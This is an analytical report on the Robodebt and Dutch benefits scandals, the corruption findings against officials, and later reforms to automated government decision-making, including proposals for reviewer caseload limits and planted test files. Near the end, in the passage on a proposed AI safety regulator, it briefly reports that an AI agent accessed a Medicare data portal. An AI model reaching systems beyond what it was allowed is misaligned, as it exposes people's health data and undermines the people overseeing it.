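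The public heard none of this testimony at the time. By law, the anti-corruption commission may hold a public hearing only in exceptional circumstances and if it is in the public interest, and Kilgour decided that this case did not qualify. Independent Australia, an opinion site, objects that the law let her decide what counts as exceptional, and that protecting reputations is a weak reason for privacy when her report names every witness. The objection has some force, because Kilgour based part of her reasoning on how witnesses behaved, which readers cannot judge for themselves. For instance, she called Mark Withnell's evidence "hesitant and dissembling". But Nettle and Kilgour were considering possible prosecutions during the hearings, and televised admissions could have made a fair trial harder.

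### Corruption and carelessness

Kilgour's report, published on 11 March 2026, found serious corrupt conduct by two people and cleared four.

| Person and role | Royal Commission's sealed chapter | Anti-corruption commission |
|---|---|---|
| Mark Withnell, manager at Human Services | Misled Cabinet about averaging | Corrupt: misled Social Services, but may not have meant to mislead Cabinet |
| Serena Wilson, deputy head of Social Services | Misled the Ombudsman | Corrupt: misled the Ombudsman in two written replies, but not at their first meeting |
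| Catherine Halbert, senior official at Social Services | Misled the Ombudsman | Not corrupt |
| Annette Musolino, chief counsel at Human Services | Dishonestly withheld legal advice in 2017 and overstated the case for averaging in 2018 | Not corrupt |
| Kathryn Campbell, head of Human Services | Helped to mislead Cabinet; stopped legal advice and a consultants' report to hide the scheme's unlawfulness | Not corrupt |
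| Scott Morrison, minister for social services | Allowed Cabinet to be misled, possibly dishonestly | Not corrupt |

Part of the difference comes from the legal tests. A royal commission can criticise anyone who fell short of their duties, including through carelessness. To refer someone, it needed only to think that its evidence might raise a corruption issue. Kilgour had to be reasonably satisfied, on the balance of probabilities, that the conduct met the anti-corruption law's definition of corrupt conduct, and graver accusations required stronger evidence.

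The definition covers conduct that could adversely affect the honest or impartial use of official powers, and conduct that breaches public trust. Kilgour took this to require dishonesty or an improper purpose, so carelessness is not corrupt, however much damage it does. A lie told to protect a government programme can be corrupt even if the official gains nothing personally. Wilson's lawyers argued for a narrower reading, under which misleading the Ombudsman would be corrupt only if it made him act dishonestly too. Kilgour rejected this because it would have exempted most lies that officials tell in their own work.

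She agreed with many of the Royal Commission's criticisms and described the scheme as serious maladministration. The law she was applying therefore does not cover most of what went wrong in Robodebt. Its definition of corruption does not include a reviewer approving a debt without reading it, or a manager setting a target that makes reading impossible.

But the two inquiries also drew different conclusions from the same facts. The Royal Commission had concluded that Campbell stopped the consultancy PwC from delivering its nearly finished report in 2017. Kilgour thought that Campbell's deputy, Malisa Golightly, had probably done so alone. Golightly managed the contract and was anxious about criticism of her role, while Campbell had already let the consultants tell the minister about the scheme's failings. Neither the department nor PwC had a written record of the decision, so both conclusions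 rest on inferences about the two women's motives. Golightly died before the Royal Commission began and could not give her side.

### What Withnell and Wilson knew

The finding against Withnell depended on how many files officials could check. In February 2015 Social Services was refusing to accept any change in how the department calculated income without new legislation. At a meeting on the 27th, Withnell told two of its officials, Murray Kimber and Paul McBride, that a revised proposal would not use averaging. He then had the proposal's wording changed, but the plan stayed the same.

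Withnell told Kilgour that he had believed what he said. In his account, officers would investigate each case and average only as a last resort, as they had for decades. She rejected this mainly because the department had nowhere near enough officers to investigate the planned 867,000 cases by hand, and nobody was proposing to hire more. Withnell had explained the staff shortage to another official in January, so he must have known that the department could reach the total only by leaving most cases unchecked.

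The Royal Commission had found that he set out to mislead Cabinet, but Kilgour did not go that far. She thought his subordinates Jason Ryman and Scott Britton might by then have persuaded him that the law already allowed averaging. She described the branch that developed the plan as marked by "profound ignorance" of social security law.

Her explanation of why an experienced public servant would lie includes workload, this time at a senior level. Withnell described years of exhaustion. His division had been through 11 or 12 budget measures in his time there and was still carrying out about half a dozen when the request for a far larger one arrived. Several witnesses described Golightly as a bully to whom staff dared not bring bad news. Kilgour thought that Golightly had probably told Withnell to do something about Social Services' objection, and that he had stopped "insisting on integrity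 in favour of a quieter life".

Withnell's description of Golightly needs some caution, because he had an obvious interest in it and Kilgour considered another part of his evidence a lie. The witnesses who supported it had mostly worked under her and also had reasons to shift blame. Still, their accounts agree, and they fit what Britton had told the Royal Commission about the fear of delivering bad news. Kilgour accepted that the circumstances might lessen Withnell's moral culpability, but they did not change the finding. She added that he would have had no defence even if Golightly had ordered him to lie, because Australian officials must disobey unlawful orders.

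Wilson also cited her workload to explain why she had approved a misleading reply to the Ombudsman in March 2017. Her lawyers argued that she was receiving hundreds of emails a day in the busiest part of the budget season. Kilgour noted that Wilson had nearly three hours to consider the reply, had staff to pick out the important messages and had never testified that she was short of time. More importantly, Wilson knew by then that Human Services was using the kind of averaging her own department had judged unlawful.

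Either official could have faced up to five years in prison for dishonestly influencing a public official. Kilgour wrote that referring them to prosecutors would have been appropriate if there had been enough admissible evidence. However, witnesses in the anti-corruption commission's hearings have to answer questions, and in return the law keeps their answers out of criminal trials. Prosecutors therefore could not have used Wilson's concession that she had probably cut a reference to the 2014 legal advice from another reply to the Ombudsman, or Withnell's admission that he wrote the misleading changes. They could have used what the two had told the Royal Commission, but Kilgour thought that evidence alone would leave a jury with reasonable doubt.

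The Dutch rule that bars the use of parliamentary inquiry testimony in criminal trials had a similar effect. Witnesses in both countries could not stay silent, so the inquiries probably learned more than a police investigation would have, but the most revealing evidence could not lead to a conviction. Withnell and Wilson had also retired, so no department could discipline them.

### Whether Morrison should have asked

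Morrison was the only politician among the six. The brief he approved in February 2015 said averaging would need a change in the law, but the submission he took to Cabinet's budget committee the next month said no legislation was necessary.

The Royal Commission thought Scott Morrison could not rely on the submission without finding out why the advice had reversed. Cabinet's rules expected ministers to take full responsibility for the accuracy of advice given under their name. The Commission thought that if he had asked Wilson, she would have told him that Human Services had apparently given up income averaging.

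Kilgour distinguished a minister's constitutional responsibility for everything their department does from personal fault. Departments often disagreed about a proposal early on and settled their differences before it reached Cabinet. Morrison was not a lawyer, and the Robodebt proposal was one of 51 in his portfolio's submission. The budget committee met constantly for six to eight weeks, four to six hours at a time. Its members worked from the finance department's summaries and usually gave little attention to the attached documents. They treated a submission as a guarantee from the heads of the departments behind it.

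Kilgour also disagreed about what Morrison would have heard if he had asked. She thought that Finn Pratt, the head of Social Services, would have consulted his officials, and that by then they had accepted Human Services' view of the law. Pratt would then have told Morrison that his department now understood the scheme better and considered it lawful. No one can test either version, but Kilgour's is somewhat more plausible because Kimber and McBride had changed their minds by 25 March.

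Kilgour's case is strong on the question of dishonesty. All the officials she asked said Morrison had never told them he wanted to avoid legislation, which the Royal Commission had suspected. Her argument that he had no reason to ask is less convincing. She used the number of reviews to show that Withnell must have known averaging remained in the plan, and inferred that the finance department must have understood this too. Morrison had read in February, however, that averaging made that number possible. She also argued that he would have spoken up if he had suspected a deception, because he would have foreseen the political damage when it came to light. But another experienced minister, Robert, went on defending the debts when his department had advice that it would probably lose in court.

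Kilgour accepted the volume of business as an excuse from Morrison but not from Wilson. This is consistent, because too much work can explain why someone missed a contradiction but not why they approved a statement they knew was false. However, the distinction gives senior people a reason not to find out whether a statement is false. The budget committee's approval of Robodebt was much like an empty check, since its members signed off a long list of proposals without the time or expertise to examine them. A contract worker who had to finalise 15 reviews a week could offer the same excuse. Thompson would expect more of the minister, who could ask any question he liked and had a department to answer it.

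Morrison welcomed the report the day it appeared. In *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct* (Morrison, 2026), he expressed sympathy for the people harmed and blamed departmental officials for giving ministers wrong advice. He said history would have been very different if Social Services had not withheld its advice that the scheme required legislation. He is right that the submission he took to Cabinet concealed the need for legislation, but he had signed a brief in February stating that it was required.

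Morrison also claimed that the investigation had shown his evidence to the Royal Commission was true. He had testified that officials told him averaging was an established practice when people did not respond, and the Commission had called this untrue. Kilgour found that officers had long used averaging, but only after looking thoroughly for better evidence. She expressly left open whether anyone had told Morrison about the practice before the Cabinet meeting, so his evidence on that point remains in dispute.

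Felicity de Somerville, a former nurse in Melbourne, told AAP that the lack of consequences was "grossly disappointing but not surprising". In 2017, Centrelink had taken A$11,500 from her account without warning, even though she had agreed to a payment plan, leaving her unable to pay for her sick daughter's medical care. Kate Chaney, an independent MP, issued a statement titled *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (Chaney, 2026). WSWS complained that none of the ministers would be held to account. These critics objected mainly to the outcome after every process had ended, rather than to Kilgour's reading of the law. No minister lost office because of the inquiries, since their party had already lost the 2022 election.

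### Frontline staff

All six people the Royal Commission referred to the anti-corruption commission, and both people named by the public service commission, were ministers or senior officials. As in the Netherlands, this was not what the moral crumple zone theory predicts, which is that blame falls on the people closest to an automated system. The Robodebt inquiries had the documents to trace decisions upwards, and many of the averaged debts had no official closely enough involved to take the blame.

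Lower-ranking staff also received some criticism. Withnell and other witnesses described the division that pursued overpayments as a "grave yard" for careers, where many staff were incompetent, burnt out or broken. Kilgour repeated this description in her report, although it came from the people who had managed the division. Frontline officers such as Colleen Taylor had seen what was wrong by early 2016, which is hard to reconcile with that description. Ignorance of the law mattered most among Withnell, Golightly, Ryman and Britton, who had developed and promoted the plan.

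Frontline staff mostly suffered in other ways, through distress, illness and in some cases trouble with their managers, such as Ms Smith's formal caution. Jeannie-Marie Blake, who works for Services Australia (formerly Human Services), took part in the Royal Commission after the scheme ended. In 2026 she brought a claim in the Federal Court, alleging that the agency had threatened and mistreated her for taking part, according to *Whistleblower alleges Services Australia threatened her over robodebt involvement* (Neilson, 2026). No court had tested these allegations at the time of that report, in July.

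Australian law makes it an offence to punish someone for giving evidence to a royal commission, so Blake's claim is serious. If she succeeds, it will mean that the agency was still penalising staff for speaking about errors after the government had accepted that the errors were real. Whatever the outcome, the case may discourage colleagues from reporting mistakes, because they can see that she has had to go to court.

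## What governments changed afterwards, and whether reviewers now have reason to check

Officials are more likely to check a decision if they have time, can see how the software reached it, have the authority to change it, and gain something by finding an error. Since 2019 governments have passed laws, opened registers and promised to listen to staff. Most of these reforms affect what officials can see or decide, and few affect their time or incentives.

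### The Dutch rules after 2019

The most useful Dutch reform changed how much parents had to repay, rather than how officials checked cases. In October 2019 the highest administrative court and then ministers abandoned the all-or-nothing rule, so a missing €100 would now cost the parent in Marseille's example €91 instead of €10,000. An official who approves such a correction without reading it may still be wrong, but the mistake no longer threatens anyone's home. The ruling also gave officials back some of the authority they had lost since 2011, because they now had to weigh the consequences for the family.

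The Dutch parliament added a hardship clause to the benefits law in 2020, sixteen years after the Council of State had recommended one. The clause gives officials more authority but also more work, because they have to learn about a family's debts, health or housing before deciding that a repayment demand is too harsh. Deciding that the demand is fair takes less time, which gives officials a reason to do so if their office counts closed files.

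In December 2022 the Dutch government opened a public register in which public bodies describe the algorithms they use. An entry for the childcare risk model that listed Dutch citizenship as an indicator might have alerted a journalist or the data protection authority years earlier. But a reviewer could not have learned from it why a particular family had a high score. Registration was also not legally required when the register opened, so an agency could leave out the algorithm that most needed attention.

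The planned replacement of childcare benefit would remove much of what officials check. The state would pay most of the cost directly to childcare providers, at the same rate for every working family whatever its income. Parents would no longer have to estimate their income in advance and repay the difference a year later. Some of the risk would move to the providers, who would claim the public money instead. The government has postponed the change from 2025 to 2029, so for now parents still depend on advances and yearly corrections.

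### What Australia accepted and what it enacted

The Australian government accepted all 56 of the Royal Commission's numbered recommendations, some only in principle (Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, *Government Response*, 2023). It rejected a closing observation that Parliament should repeal the exemption for Cabinet documents in the freedom of information law. Some accounts count this observation as a 57th recommendation.

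The recommendations the government accepted vary in how much they commit it to do. Under recommendations 17.1 and 17.2, it need only "consider" a legal framework and an audit body for automated decisions, so accepting them did not commit it to creating either. Elsewhere in the same document, the government says it has committed to developing a framework, but it gives no date.

| Recommendation | What has happened | Effect on a reviewer |
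|---|---|---|
| 13.1: consult frontline staff on new programmes | Accepted | A chance to warn managers before launch |
| 13.2: let staff give feedback, and respond to it | Accepted | Errors are easier to report, if managers act |
| 17.1: consistent legal framework for automation | Accepted; still in development in 2026 | None yet |
| 17.2: body to monitor and audit automated decisions | Accepted; the government promised to consider one | None yet |
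| 23.7: inquiries into former agency heads, and disciplinary declarations against former staff | Parliament enacted the inquiries in August 2024 | None directly |

The Australian Government's *Update on Robodebt royal commission reforms* (2024) reports that the government had fully implemented 28 recommendations in less than a year. Bill Shorten, then minister for government services, said Services Australia had completed 25 of the 26 that concerned it (HR Career, *Shorten lauds services shift*). The welfare council ACOSS objected in *Key Robodebt RC recommendations still not implemented two years on* (2025) that "alarming flaws" remained in the social security system. The government's counts give every recommendation equal weight, whether it concerns a training course or a law.

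On staff feedback, the government responded that Services Australia already had various ways for employees to raise concerns. Colleen Taylor could raise concerns too, but nobody had to act on what she wrote. Recommendation 13.2 does ask managers to review and respond to feedback, but it would be stronger with a deadline, like the three months the Commission proposed for draft legal advice.

None of the Royal Commission's recommendations limits how many files an officer may handle or restricts volume targets. The closest are two about the budget, which require departments to document the assumptions behind compliance savings and show them to the finance department. If these had applied in 2015, someone might have challenged the A$1.1 billion savings forecast, and a smaller forecast would have needed fewer reviews. The Commission traced much of the harm to the promised savings, so it is odd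 that it did so little about how targets reach the people closing files.

Payroll data has probably done more than any new rule to change what officers know. Under Single Touch Payroll, employers report wages to the tax office electronically each time they pay staff. By late 2023 most employers used it, and Services Australia could use the data to pre-fill recipients' income reports. An officer with this data could see that the worker who earned A$26,000 in half a year had 13 fortnights with wages and 13 without, and would have no reason to average the income. The data doesn't cover every employer and helps less with old debts, but it gives officers the fortnightly earnings that Robodebt's designers had chosen not to collect.

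Parliament of Australia's *Public Service Amendment Act (No. 2) 2024* (2024) lets the public service commissioner decide whether a former agency head broke the code of conduct, including for conduct before the Act existed. The government had also promised disciplinary declarations against former heads and employees, so that people could be sanctioned after they retired, but the Act doesn't include them. A department head who resigns before being sanctioned therefore still risks no more than a published finding, as Campbell and Leon did.

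Another law addresses the conduct that led to the corruption finding against Serena Wilson. According to the Australian Public Service Commission's *Enhanced oversight of the APS*, an Act in force since 15 February 2025 strengthens the Ombudsman's powers to investigate departments. The Royal Commission had asked for a legal duty on department heads and staff to use their best endeavours to help the Ombudsman. The Act makes it riskier for a senior official to leave out an awkward legal opinion, but it does not help a frontline officer who has found a wrong debt and has to persuade a team leader.

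### A law on automated decisions, still to come

The Attorney-General's Department consulted the public on a framework for automated decision-making between November 2024 and January 2025, according to its *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025). In July 2026 the government was still at an early stage. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that it had assigned the attorney-general to lead the framework's development, as one of five priorities for AI safety.

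The Office of Parliamentary Counsel (OPC), which drafts federal laws, issued a narrower rule first. Its *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026) requires a system that itself makes administrative decisions under a law to have express authority in that law. This would have forced Robodebt's planners to go to Parliament, which they were trying to avoid. But Parliament can still authorise a system in which nobody checks the decisions.

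A 2026 bill on the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for disabled people, would let computer systems make "evaluative determinations", including exercising a discretion and forming a state of mind. Ed Santow, a former human rights commissioner, objected that this would automate decisions that normally rely on human judgement and make them harder to review. He seems right about review, because a decision that depends on judgement may have no single correct answer against which a later reviewer could check the software.

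Kate Chaney, an independent MP, introduced a bill with the opposite approach on 7 September 2026. Her *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) proposes one standard for the whole government. Agencies would have to disclose where they use automation, humans would oversee high-risk decisions and be able to override them, and people would have a right to a fast review. The bill would also generally prevent agencies from automating discretionary judgements, according to OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026). The House of Representatives had held no recorded vote on it by late November. Chaney told parliament that the government had implemented neither recommendation 17.1 nor 17.2, according to The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* (2026).

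Chaney's bill would give reviewers authority, which is an improvement, but an agency could still comply by assigning 120 files a day to one person with override powers. Automation can free public servants to concentrate on complex cases, as Chaney argues, but only if the agency keeps them on after introducing the software. Michigan had laid off a third of its unemployment staff a year before it switched on MiDAS.

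Disclosure rules are changing faster than oversight. MinterEllison's *OAIC seeks feedback on automated decision-making* (2026) describes a new duty for organisations covered by the Privacy Act to disclose automated decision-making from 10 December 2026. Agencies' earlier disclosure was poor. In January the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner examined the websites of 23 agencies with legal authority to automate decisions. Four said that they did so, nine mentioned automation without confirming that they used it, and none published a policy on its use. Recipients who know that software made a decision have a better idea of what to challenge, but the officials who handle the challenges get no extra time.

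In November the government also proposed an AI safety regulator, after an AI agent accessed a Medicare data portal, according to iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*. The regulator would meet recommendation 17.2 only if it could audit the government's own decisions about people.

### Assessors who could not overrule the tool

While the framework was in development, Australia introduced a new system with the same fault as earlier ones. In November 2025 the health department made the Integrated Assessment Tool mandatory for deciding how much home care older people receive. A human assessor visits the person and enters the data, and the tool sets the level of funding. Assessors could not change the result. HelloCare (2026), a trade news site, reports that they had expected to use their clinical judgement, and that the government removed this ability when it launched the programme.

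Unlike in Robodebt, the assessors had met the person, were trained to judge the case and had in effect already checked it, but they lacked the authority to override the tool. Some people whose health had got worse asked for a reassessment and received a lower level of support. *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool* (Aged Care Insite, 2026) reports that the department had received 834 requests for internal review by mid-2026, and that the industry body Ageing Australia said it had more than 150 examples of incorrect outcomes. Neither number is an error rate, since many people never ask for a review and some who ask are wrong. An override button would have produced much better evidence by recording how often assessors disagreed with the tool.

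In July the Senate passed a bill, against the government's votes, that would let assessors overturn the tool's result if they believed it had underestimated someone's needs or priority. The minister, Sam Rae, instead promised his own form of human oversight (Egan, *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*, 2026). In August the Senate backed a motion to abolish the tool (Australian Greens, *Labor humiliation*, 2026). By September the government had introduced a fix, but Chaney says it applies only to results that are "clearly incorrect".

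That wording gives assessors a reason to accept a result they think is probably too low. To change it, they have to decide that it is *clearly* too low, and they may have to defend that decision to a manager. Accepting it requires no such defence. The Senate's bill sets a lower threshold, but it too would let assessors correct errors in one direction only.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman found in August 2025 that the government had unlawfully cancelled the payments of 964 jobseekers between April 2022 and July 2024, according to The Point, a news site. Brookes (2026) reports in *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot* that the employment department planned to resume some of its most severe automated penalties in late October 2026, more than two years after it began suspending them. The department said it was making the necessary IT changes and improving guidance and training. These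 changes may reduce errors and help staff recognise them, but they don't give staff more time for each case. Advocates complained that the government had not shown how it had fixed the unlawful decisions.

### Protection for staff who report errors

Taylor and Ms Smith lost more by reporting errors than they would have by ignoring them. Whistleblower law is meant to change this, and Australia has been slow to reform it. The attorney-general, Michelle Rowland, said in 2025 that the government would introduce reforms by the end of that year. *Public sector whistleblower reforms* (Attorney-General's Department, 2025) describes her department's draft, which would clarify the protections and create a Whistleblower Ombudsman within the Commonwealth Ombudsman's office. The department received 16 submissions and was still working on the bill in late November.

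Civil society groups thought the draft fell short of a regime whistleblowers could trust, according to Human Rights Watch's *Joint civil society submission* (2025). In March 2026 the Australia Institute, a think tank, was still calling for a separate Whistleblower Protection Authority. There is some case for a separate body, because Robodebt's departments misled the Ombudsman's office in 2017 and then used its report to defend the scheme. The counter-argument is that the office now has stronger powers and a new body would take years to build.

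Public servants often fail to report even obvious misconduct. The Point reports that they admitted to witnessing at least 554 instances of corruption, such as nepotism and fraud, without reporting them. A wrong debt looks much less like misconduct than a bribe does, so officials are probably even less likely to report one. Better protection would make reporting less risky, but it would not make anyone check the file in the first place.

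### What the EU's AI Act asks of overseers

Under the European Union's AI Act, AI systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim essential benefits are high-risk. Article 14 requires providers to design such systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and disregard or reverse it. Article 26 requires the deployer, such as a benefits agency, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

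These duties cover information and authority well. They would not be met where reviewers saw a high score without the reasons, as in the Dutch case, or where assessors could not change a result, as in Australia. Neither article sets a number of cases per overseer or a minimum time for each one. A court could read "necessary support" to include enough time, but an agency could read it to mean only a manual and a help desk. The Act also does not address what overseers gain by finding errors. It may not cover some of the worst systems, because its definition of AI is not meant to include software that only follows rules written by people. Robodebt's averaging and Michigan's logic tree would probably fall outside it.

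The duties for these systems were supposed to apply from 2 August 2026, but in 2026 the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027. Public authorities have until August 2030 for systems already in use. In the meantime, an EU country that wants to limit its reviewers' caseload has to do so under its own law.

### Child benefit and the missing return flights

In 2025 the UK tax authority, HMRC, stopped child benefit for about 23,500 families after Home Office travel records suggested they had left the country for good. Thousands of them were still living in the UK. Some people had flown out of Belfast and come home through Dublin, which left no record of their return, and others had booked flights they never took. As with Robodebt's letters, any exact count of the errors depends on which families replied.

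During the pilot, HMRC compared the travel records with its own payroll data to see if the parent was still working in the UK. It removed this step to simplify the process when it expanded the scheme. The payroll check would not have helped parents without a job, but it would have cleared many of the others before anyone wrote to them. Instead, payments stopped first, and parents then had to prove that they lived in the country.

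Caseload explains little here, because HMRC held both sets of data and a computer could compare them without any official having to ring an employer. As in Robodebt, the agency saved itself a step by leaving out the check, and the people affected, here families, bore the consequences of the errors. The government also had a savings figure to meet, having announced that the crackdown would save £350 million over five years.

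The response was much faster than in Australia, where the government defended its process for years. After press reports in the autumn, the House of Commons Treasury Committee demanded an explanation. HMRC apologised, restored the payroll check and said it would give people a month to reply before stopping their payments. HMRC may have learned from Robodebt, or the difference may only reflect how easily a family can show that it never emigrated, whereas a debt calculated by averaging income is much harder to explain to a newspaper.

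### Limits, planted errors and equal effort

The most direct remedy for caseload pressure is to limit how many files each reviewer handles. In the hypothetical office of fifty reviewers, the limit would be eight files a day each, or 400 in all. California has had a similar limit on the number of patients per hospital nurse since 2004. Research generally links lighter nursing workloads with fewer deaths, but much of it compares hospitals that also differ in other ways. No comparable evidence exists for benefits offices.

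The obvious objection to a caseload limit is its cost, which matters more for some decisions than others. An agency that chases debts can limit its caseload by sending fewer letters, as Australia did when its officers picked 20,000 files a year. It gives up some real debts, probably the small and doubtful ones. An agency that decides who gets help cannot do this, because people are waiting. The Dutch foundation that assesses victims' damage already has a long queue, and a strict limit would mean hiring many more people or making parents wait longer. Such agencies might do better to let officials approve claims quickly and apply the limit only to refusals and demands for money.

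Planted test files would show whether reviewers are reading at all. Airport security already uses software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and records which screeners notice. If the office planted a deliberate error in 2 per cent of its 400 daily files, that would be eight test files a day, or a day's work for one of fifty reviewers. If reviewers caught 120 of the 160 planted in a month of 20 working days, the office would know that they catch about 75 per cent of such errors, give or take seven points. Comparing catch rates in busy and quiet months would also provide the evidence on workload that the inquiries lacked.

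Test files change the reviewer's incentives too. In the earlier example, an official gave up 2 points to check a file and gained only 1 on average, and so approved files unread. Suppose that 2 per cent of files are planted, that anyone who reads a planted file will see the error, and that an official who misses it loses 100 points. Checking a file then gains the official another 0.02 × 100 = 2 points on average, which brings the total to about 3 and makes reading worthwhile. If the official lost only 10 points for a miss, the addition would be 0.2 and the official would still approve files unread.

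Staff may reasonably see this as a trap, especially if their managers also set the pace of work. Each reviewer in the example would see only about three planted files a month, too few to judge anyone fairly in less than a year. Reviewers may also learn to recognise the fakes, and the office has to make sure that no real person receives a letter because of one. The method is fairer when it tests the office as a whole and the results go to an outside auditor.

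Publishing override rates takes almost no effort, since the software can count overrides. But a low rate could mean either that the software is usually right or that reviewers aren't checking, so an office would also have to recheck a random sample of approvals from scratch, say 100 a month. At 45 minutes each, this takes 75 hours, a little over 1 per cent of the fifty reviewers' time. A minister who dislikes the published rate might set a target for it, and officials might then overrule correct results to meet it.

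Requiring equal effort to accept or reject a recommendation would remove the imbalance that critics see in the Home Office's immigration tool. Suppose every decision needs a specific written reason that takes two minutes. A reviewer with eight files a day would spend 16 minutes writing reasons, which is little time for a record that someone can later read. But a reviewer with 120 files would spend four hours of a six-hour day writing them, leaving one minute to read each file.
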